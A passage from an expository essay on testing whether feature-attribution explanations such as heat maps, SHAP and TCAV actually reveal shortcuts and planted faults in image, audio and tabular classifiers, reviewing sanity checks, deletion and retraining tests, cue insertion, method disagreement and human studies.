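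Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave different maps as the weights of a network trained on ImageNet were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random, and still outlined the bird in the photograph. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird without using any model, so a neat outline of an animal is no evidence that a map is faithful.

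The bird remained visible in the integrated gradients maps for random networks because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and that difference contains the bird's shape. But the signs of the scores were scrambled. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who displays only the size of the scores could miss the change in signs.

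A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95 percent of the training images right, which it can do only by memorising them, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. The gradient maps changed substantially, but the integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the digit. This test is more relevant to faults in the training data, since a method whose maps change little when all the labels are shuffled can hardly reveal a few wrong ones.

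Passing the weight test proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the usual measure of similarity between two maps, which compares them patch by patch:

$$\text{similarity}=m\cdot\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B)+c}{\text{var}(A)+\text{var}(B)+c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are matching patches of the two maps, $m$ compares their mean scores, cov is the covariance between them, var is the variance within each, and $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance and similarity are both about zero, so a program that ignores the model and outputs random noise would do extremely well on this test.

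A faithful map can also fail the weight randomisation test. If a network's early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Some networks have connections that bypass a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output, and a faithful map should hardly change either. Binder and colleagues tested explanation methods by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which do poorly on weight randomisation, clearly beat plain and integrated gradients on this test.

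The argument about the lake holds only while the early layers keep their trained weights, so it doesn't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is random. It seems sensible to distrust a method that fails this complete version of the test, but not to use the test to rank the methods that pass.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top features are missing, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. If the ranking is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

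In the invented radiograph, the output was 0.8 with both the hospital tag and the opacity, 0.7 with the tag alone and 0.3 with the opacity alone. An explanation that ranks the tag first has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.1. One that ranks the opacity first has a comprehensiveness of 0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.5, so the explanation that ranks the tag first correctly scores better on both measures.

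Some measures of faithfulness test very little. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to satisfy this condition pass trivially. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods.

A drop also means little without a comparison. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies a deletion test to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the highest-scoring location changed the networks' decision in about half of the steps. The same procedure changed 27 percent of decisions in one network with random weights and 12 percent in another, although neither had learned anything about routes.

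The main difficulty is that an input with parts missing looks unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the fall therefore happened because the altered pictures were unlike those the first network had trained on, rather than because useful information was lost. Even a worthless heat map could have seemed to pick out important pixels.

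### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30 percent, with an average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

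The networks are retrained on images with missing pixels, so a loss of accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels contained information. On three large collections of images, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better at picking out important pixels than random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average squared or similar values over many noisy copies of the image, did far better.

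This result is striking, but ROAR judges a map by retrained networks, not the network the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the test measures how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains the original model. The example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining has the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Deleting those 12 quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy when it was not retrained, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were deleted too. They conclude that retraining exposed a bad ranking.

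But all 16 features also contained some of the same random noise. The model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. A least-squares fit does give the 12 weight for this reason, so the original model did depend on them. The ranking misidentified which features carry information about the label, but deletion without retraining correctly showed that the model would perform worse without the 12.

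Redundant features make ROAR especially unreliable for testing explanations that expose shortcuts. Suppose a classifier identifies horse photographs by their source tag, and a faithful heat map marks the tag. After someone deletes the tags and retrains, the new classifier can learn to recognise the horse instead, and its accuracy may not fall at all. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that correctly exposed the shortcut. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall when other features contain the same information, and suggest deleting different amounts of the input to look for a sudden drop.

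The shape of the deleted area can also leak information. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped, and a new network can learn from that shape. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a later test called ROAD was designed to address this leak and fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining.

Blurring a heat map can improve its result on both ROAR and ROAD, even though blurring uses only the map and so adds no information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

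The likely reason is that blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together. On a dataset of bird species, retrained networks were still 71 percent accurate when a random half of each image's pixels was removed, but only 28 percent accurate when the same area was removed as one randomly placed rectangle. Scattered missing pixels resemble their neighbours, so little information is lost, whereas a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. Clumping may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

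### Inserting the suspected cue

Once someone suspects a particular cue, a cue insertion test gives more direct evidence than any of these. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for it. Take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to a given class $k$. Add the cue to each one. The spurious score is the share that the model now assigns to $k$:

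$$\text{SC}=P\big(\text{model assigns } x \text{ with the cue to } k \;\big|\; \text{model does not assign } x \text{ to } k\big)$$

In an invented example, an investigator collects 400 photographs that have no source tag and that a classifier does not label "horse". When the investigator pastes a tag into the lower left corner of each, the classifier labels 348 of them "horse", which gives a score of 0.87. The investigator then pastes a plain patch of the same size into the same corner of the original photographs, and the classifier labels 12 of them "horse", or 0.03. The patch test is not part of the score's definition, but it shows that covering that corner has little effect by itself. With 400 photographs, the sampling error on the 0.87 is about three percentage points either way.

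Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues they tested. These thresholds produce clear-cut models for an experiment, but they are not safety limits. A score of 0.4 for a hospital tag would fall between the two and still be a serious fault.

A model can use a cue that gets a low score, because the score counts only changes of class. In the radiograph example, adding the opacity to a film with neither cue raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3. If the classifier reports pneumonia only above 0.5, the opacity scores zero. Recording the average change in probability as well would reveal the effect. A cue may also change the class only when certain other features are present. For example, a tag might change it for a photograph of a field but not for one of a kitchen. Varying the starting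 images helps, as does putting the cue where it appears in the training data.

Inserting a cue into text, as in the hidden-cue tests of language models, usually means rewriting a sentence, which risks changing something else.

The spurious score also makes it possible to test heat maps on models whose reliance on a cue is known. The researchers added a tag to images in one class of each training set and trained some models that relied on the tag and normal models that ignored it. They ran both kinds of model on images with the tag and compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 means identical.

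| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model relies on tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the X-rays, the maps were somewhat closer to the ideal when the model relied on the tag. For the dogs, there was almost no difference, and the plain gradient did slightly worse on the model that relied on the tag. A bright tag in a heat map may therefore mean only that the image contains a tag. Guided backpropagation scored highest in every column, which is consistent with its resemblance to an edge detector, since a printed tag has many edges.

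Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blurred background as a cue, and all the attribution methods revealed it poorly. To confirm that a model relies on a visible cue, they advise explaining inputs that contain the cue and explaining the class associated with it. A cue insertion test should follow, because the heat map could look the same for a model that ignores the cue.

### When methods disagree

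Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared less about the exact scores than about the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled two explanations that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

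Krishna and colleagues measure how far two explanations agree by comparing their $k$ top-ranked features. Feature agreement is the share of these features that appear in both lists, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. If one method's top three are income, age and postcode, in that order, and another's are age, income and debt, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

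One study compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring the same superpixels, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

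Comparing explanation methods with each other doesn't show whether they are faithful. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they define a contribution differently, and two closely related methods can agree because they share a weakness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but this could increase agreement without making any explanation more faithful.

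Deletion tests may not show which explanation is faithful. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, three gradient-based methods did almost equally well on deletion but highlighted different kinds of feature. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of practitioners' responses to disagreements between methods showed them either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. If the methods disagree about a cue that would matter if the model used it, the investigator can insert the cue and test whether the model relies on it.

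Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that someone can build a model that discriminates but whose explanations show no sign of it. Explanations that look unbiased therefore can't rule out discrimination when the developer has a reason to hide it.

### A limit that better software cannot remove

A better attribution method may not resolve some disagreements. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than chance at answering some questions about a model. This result depends on the theorem's conditions and is easy to overstate.

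Fix an input $x$, one of its features $j$, a distance $\delta$ and a baseline, which is the distribution of inputs that the method compares $x$ with. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has as feature $j$ moves up to $\delta$ either way and the other features stay put. For example, the output might rise in one case and fall in the other. Call the behaviours $g_0$ and $g_1$. The theorem assumes the following:

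- The method is complete. For every model, the scores add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The range from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$ lies inside a wider open interval of possible values, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the wider interval but outside the range.
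- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it includes every function that follows that behaviour whenever feature $j$ is in the range, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous with two linear pieces outside the range.

Now take any rule that chooses between $g_0$ and $g_1$ using only the method's scores for $x$. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models in the class that have behaviour $g_0$. Its sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. The theorem states that

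$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so it already reaches the limit.

Attribution scores that satisfy completeness add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, so they may not show how the model responds to small changes near the input. Consider hypothetical models with one feature, where the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and we change the feature by $\delta = 0.2$. Completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(1)-f(0)$. Suppose model A outputs 0 at 0, 0.3 at 0.8, 0.5 at 1 and 0.7 at 1.2, while model B outputs 0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 at the same points. The feature scores 0.5 in both, but near the input, raising it raises A's output and lowers B's. It would also score 0.5 in a third model that outputs 0 at 0 and 0.5 everywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, where these small changes have no effect.

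SHAP may still give useful answers for a particular network despite the theorem. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over all the models allowed, and a rule that fails in the worst case can work well on the models that training produces. If the model is known to be linear, the richness condition doesn't hold, and the scores are enough to answer the question.

The theorem also depends on the question being about changes smaller than the distance to the baseline. A tag that is either present or absent doesn't fit, since the obvious question is what would happen without it, and its absence may be the baseline. The theorem covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues think it could extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

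Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanations could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because they describe the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to chance, but each test concerned a single pixel, and an investigator looking for a watermark wants to know about a whole region.

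Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too steeply. A cue insertion test also queries the model directly, but a few hundred inputs can be enough because it tests one specific change instead of every possible small one.

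### Using a readable model instead

This testing is necessary because the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. She argues that explaining a black box is likely to perpetuate bad practice, because it makes an unreadable model seem acceptable when a readable one might have worked. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position, adds that most people never try to build a readable model, and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

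The pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described supports Rudin's case. Because the model was readable, any doctor could see and question its rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, without having to suspect asthma in advance or pick the right patient to explain. Questioning the rule led back to the records, in which patients with asthma had survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same association and scored well on tests without anyone noticing the problem.

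The rule was easy to catch because asthma had its own column and any doctor would know that asthma is dangerous. A readable model that relied on an obscure billing code could contain the same fault without alarming anyone.

One reply to Rudin is that some models have no readable substitute. A rule list can match COMPAS on a table with a few columns, but nobody can write one that does what a large language model does. It is debatable which models lack a substitute, since Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes. In other cases, the model is already in use and the investigator cannot replace it.

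An investigator in that position could still fit a readable model to the same training data and look for strange rules. These would show what a model can learn from the data, but the existing model may have learned something different. BERT and RoBERTa, for instance, learned different shortcuts from the same sentence pairs.

The other reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Rudin's objection is strongest when an explanation is accepted without further testing, for example when a court accepts it as the reason for a risk score, and much weaker when the explanation only suggests what to test. Heat maps suggested that a classifier was using a source tag to identify horses, and pasting the tag onto a car confirmed it. Heat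 maps also pointed to the watermark on ImageNet's images of garbage trucks, but one experiment was enough to show that it had only a slight effect. The greater risk is that no explanation draws attention to a cue the model uses, because then nobody will think to test it.

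## Whether people find faults they did not expect

When researchers show that an explanation exposed a fault in training data, they have usually known about the fault beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the snowy pictures of wolves themselves, so they could recognise a good heat map when they saw one. An investigator with an unfamiliar model can't do that. To find out whether explanations help someone in that position, researchers plant a fault and keep quiet about it:

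1. They put the fault into a training set, train a model, and confirm that the model relies on it, for instance with a cue insertion test.
2. They train a clean model of the same kind without the fault.
3. They show people explanations from these models without revealing which model is which.
4. They ask whether each model is fit for use, and why.

The researchers here have a complete list of the faults, which nobody has for a real dataset, so they can count the ones an investigator missed. They need a clean model because a person who distrusts everything would catch every faulty model, but would also flag the clean one. Comparison with a group that sees only the models' outputs shows how much the explanations add.

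Experiments with planted cues somewhat favor explanations, because the cues are often cruder than natural ones and people asked to assess a model look harder for problems than a busy developer might. A failure to find the planted cue is therefore more informative than a success.

### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In their 2020 experiments with planted backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues first compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the sky or bamboo. The ideal map weighted each part of that background by how strongly the method highlighted it with no animal in front. The average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98 for the 15 methods tested. Someone reading the maps should therefore have had a good chance of noticing the planted background, but almost no chance of noticing wrong training labels, which had barely changed the maps.

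The results with people were the opposite. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an invented company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

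| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers were firmest in rejecting the model trained on wrong labels, although its heat maps were almost no help in judging it. By their own account, they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions.

In the test with the planted background, most testers noticed that the maps highlighted a part of the picture they hadn't expected, but they were unsure what to conclude, and some still recommended the model. Maps from two of the methods may have lowered the ratings, but with integrated gradients the faulty and clean models got the same median rating.

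Relying on predictions can catch a model that makes obvious mistakes, but not one whose shortcut also works on the test images.

### Three cues and three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues followed this with a larger study in 2022. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They planted three cues (a tag, a vertical stripe and a blurred background) in three sets of images: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue appeared in only one class, which for the hand X-rays was children before puberty.

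The engineer can go wrong in two ways. If she looks at a film without a tag, the heat map may give no hint of a problem. If she looks at a film with a tag, the map may highlight the tag even when the model ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues defined a measure for each case:

$$\text{cause for concern}=s\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\,E_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{false alarm}=s\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x_c),\,E_{\text{clean}}(x_c)\big)$$

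Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x_c$ is the same image with the cue, $E$ is the heat map for the faulty or the clean model, and $s$ is the visual similarity of two maps. Both measures should be low. A high false-alarm score means that a clean model looks as guilty as a faulty one. These are the results for the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, cause for concern | Hand X-rays, false alarm | Dog breeds, cause for concern | Dog breeds, false alarm |
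|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The false-alarm scores are worrying, and they fit the finding that heat maps often mark a tag the model ignores. The other measure is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take it as evidence that heat maps don't reveal an unknown cue, but by their own rule of thumb a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means only weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the methods. The difference may still be useless to the engineer, because she has no clean model to compare hers with, and the maps from two clean models that started from different random weights might differ just as much.

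TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only properties that a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and clean models were statistically indistinguishable.

When given a film with the tag, influence functions ranked more tagged training films near the top for faulty models than for clean ones. A common check on such a list is whether the top examples belong to the same class as the input. But faulty models did better on this check than clean ones, presumably because the tagged films were all in one class, so an engineer who used it would have trusted the faulty model more.

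Adebayo and colleagues also looked at ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts first. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

### With and without a warning

For the human part of the 2022 study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, on the same scale from 1 to 5. About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one group explicitly about possible spurious cues and didn't tell the other. These are the median ratings:

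| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning rated the faulty model 3, a point lower than people who saw no explanation, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who gave that rating would probably not have stopped the deployment.

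The warning alone did not help, since warned people with no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the clean one. TCAV's success with a warning is unsurprising, because it tests named properties and a warned person knows which property to look for.

### A watermark that the model had not learned to use

The false-alarm measure was one result among many in the 2022 study. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made false alarms the main question. They created three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it didn't appear.

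They trained 25 neural networks on each version and tested them on all three versions. The table gives the percent chance that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

| Trained on | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
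| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row used the watermark as a shortcut, doing best where it appeared with dogs and much worse where it didn't. The watermark had almost no effect on the networks in the second row.

Clark and colleagues then used five methods to make heat maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was close to 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever dataset the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, while the dataset the network had learned from explained only 2 or 3 percent. Someone looking at a heat map could therefore hardly distinguish a network that used the watermark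 as a shortcut from one that didn't.

Clark and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning that the maps mostly mark whatever is bright or sharply outlined. They found further evidence when they reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it. This makes sense for methods that multiply by the pixel's value, because white is now 0 and bright pixels therefore get low scores.

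These highlights are not necessarily all false. Networks trained without watermarks still responded to them, since their performance fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when most of the dog images had one. A heat map that highlights the watermark for these networks is therefore partly right about what affects the output, though it is not evidence of a fault in the training data.

A network can also make legitimate use of an uninformative watermark. The mark brightens whatever lies beneath it, so a network may need to recognise the mark in order to discount that effect. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, and warn that "correcting" a model that uses one could make it less accurate. An investigator who saw the watermark highlighted in an explanation could therefore harm the network by removing its ability to detect the mark.

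Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of each score, so their measure can't show whether the watermark pushed a network towards "dog" or "cat". A shortcut should push consistently towards "dog", so maps that kept the signs might have separated the networks better. The experiment used one type of network, with each method's default settings.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The explanations from four of the five methods again depended far more on the brightness of the test image than on what the network had learned. Deconvolution, an older method that works backwards through the network, was the exception. It gave more weight to altered brightness only in networks that had learned to use it, though the effect was slight.

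### What this does to the horse case

Clark and colleagues were responding to a study of horse photographs, and they used the same LRP settings. Researchers often cite the source tag highlighted in that study as proof that LRP reveals what a model has learned. If LRP heat maps highlight a watermark for almost any network, the highlighted tag was weak evidence that the classifier relied on it.

The conclusion about the horse classifier still stands because it rests on the experiment of pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car, which is just as convincing without a heat map.

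The original study also contains some evidence against explaining the maps by salience alone. For the same photographs, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag, whereas an edge detector would have marked the same things for both models. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two models were of different kinds and LRP needs different rules for each.

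Explanations did better with a fault planted in audio recordings. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise emotions from speech, with coughs added to its training recordings as a cue. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one example, the most important moment was the cough for the faulty model and the word "great" for a clean model. The clean model's explanation still gave the cough some weight, which the paper describes as reasonable because that model's training data probably contained very few coughs. Someone who saw only this explanation would have to decide whether that weight was a problem.

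### Information that people cannot see

These results leave open whether the explanations lack information about the fault or whether people fail to extract it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a trained classifier:

1. Train 100 faulty and 100 clean models on simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted cue.
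2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind and train a classifier to tell which explanations came from faulty models.
3. Test it on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50 percent means it found nothing useful. The table shows the range of scores across the three cues on two datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid shapes in a coloured scene).

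| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples (a version of TracIn) | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All of these are above chance. The most surprising result concerns 3dshapes images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that a person could use, yet the classifier identified the faulty models at least 98 percent of the time.

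So explanations can carry traces of a shortcut even when the input doesn't contain the cue. This contradicts the strongest reading of the 2022 results, that explanations are useless unless someone knows what to look for. But it doesn't yet give engineers a way to find faults they don't expect. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same fault it was meant to detect, and anyone who can build those models already knows about the fault. It may also have picked up some general side effect of training on altered images. A more useful test would be to train the classifier on some kinds of fault and try it on others.

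Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures from 2022. In their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on both the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures, almost the same as the maps of an invented perfect method. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between two random images. The two results probably differ because the similarity formula contains a constant, and when the values in the maps are small compared with it, any two maps get a high similarity score. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between such scores, but it doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

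Putting a hidden pattern into words can make it visible. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions and has several audio-language models describe each one. A language model then lists the recurring descriptions. In datasets with controlled correlations, this revealed a model that relied on laughter to detect applause. A person who reads "laughter" in the list for "applause" doesn't have to know about the fault in advance, but must judge whether it is one.

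### Other studies with people

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2024 review of human studies, concludes that heat maps are a valuable tool for detecting bias in a model, despite the risks. This conclusion is more optimistic than the results of the planted-fault experiments. The review's evidence is mixed on whether heat maps help people understand the role of particular image features. They helped in one study, and in another they helped or harmed depending on how accurate the model was.

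*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 online participants tried to learn to predict a classifier's decisions. The classifiers included a deliberately biased husky and wolf model. Some participants saw uninformative explanations, to test whether having something extra to look at made people pay more attention. They predicted the decisions less well than people who saw no explanation. A heat map that mostly outlines the animal may therefore do some harm if people take it as a description of what the model uses.

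In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare LRP maps from pairs of face-recognition models. Each pair had a fair model, trained on balanced data, and a biased model, trained on data that showed faces of one skin tone, either light or dark, only from the front. People favoured the fair model in 52.8 percent of trials when the dark-skinned faces were restricted, which is close to chance. They chose the biased model in 58.1 percent of trials when the light-skinned faces were restricted. The participants were not experts, and a restricted range of poses is a subtle fault that isn't located in any one part of a picture.

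Professional knowledge may not be enough to reveal a model's bias either. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* reports that clinicians had trouble recognising a biased diagnostic model even when explanations showed that it used irrelevant information.

The way an explanation is presented also affects people's judgement. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares displays from six explanation tools on loan decisions and finds that people who better understood a biased model trusted it less. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that padding an explanation with material such as accuracy statistics led people to give the model support it didn't deserve. The groups had only 27 or 28 people each, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

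### How practitioners search for faults

In most of these experiments, people judged explanations that someone else had chosen, but practitioners can choose which images to open, make a guess and check it. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners do this for an hour each. The participants had to decide whether a former intern's classifier for ten bird species was ready to use, and suggest improvements if it wasn't.

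Balayn and colleagues planted several faults in the data. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but some test photographs didn't. The pine grosbeaks in the training set were mostly red males, so the classifier mistook yellow females for another species. Hooded mergansers appeared on water in both the training and test photographs, so the classifier could recognise them by the water and still be right.

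The practitioners had heat maps, written lists of the features the classifier used for each species, and a table showing which species it confused. They found an average of 3.5 faults each, with suitable corrections, and the best found seven. Some corrections were quite specific, such as treating male and female grosbeaks as separate classes. This is much better than one would expect from the ratings of the dog classifiers.

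The conditions were also easier, because the practitioners knew that the model might need work, and the researchers raised four specific failures for discussion after the practitioners had explored freely. Nobody did the task without the explanations, so the study doesn't show how many faults practitioners would have found with only the table of confused species. Three experienced practitioners, whom the researchers left out of the plotted results, found fewer than two faults because they didn't want to search for them through the model's features.

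The practitioners also made mistakes. Some assumed that whatever a heat map highlighted in a correctly classified photograph was something the classifier should use, and judged the misclassified photographs against it. Others settled on a cause after a few images and proposed a correction without checking it. One decided early that the classifier had a general colour bias, found more images that seemed to fit, and stopped looking for anything else. The 2024 review cites this study when it warns that heat maps can encourage confirmation bias.

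Most practitioners began with the classifier's errors and didn't consider that a correct prediction might rest on a bad feature until the researchers prompted them. A few found such cases by chance when they opened correctly classified photographs for comparison and saw the background highlighted. Others read the list of features for a whole species and noticed a word like "water" or "branch". Neither group had to suspect the fault beforehand, but both had to examine a species that the classifier seemed to recognise well.

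## Bias against groups of people and what explanations miss

The practitioners in the bird study knew that water isn't part of a merganser, so the word "water" in a list of features was enough to make some of them suspicious. Unfairness towards a group of people is often harder to recognise, because every feature in the explanation may look like a good reason. How much a faithful explanation reveals depends on how the unfairness got into the model:

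- The model may use a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex or race that the law forbids as a ground for the decision. A faithful explanation can show this directly.
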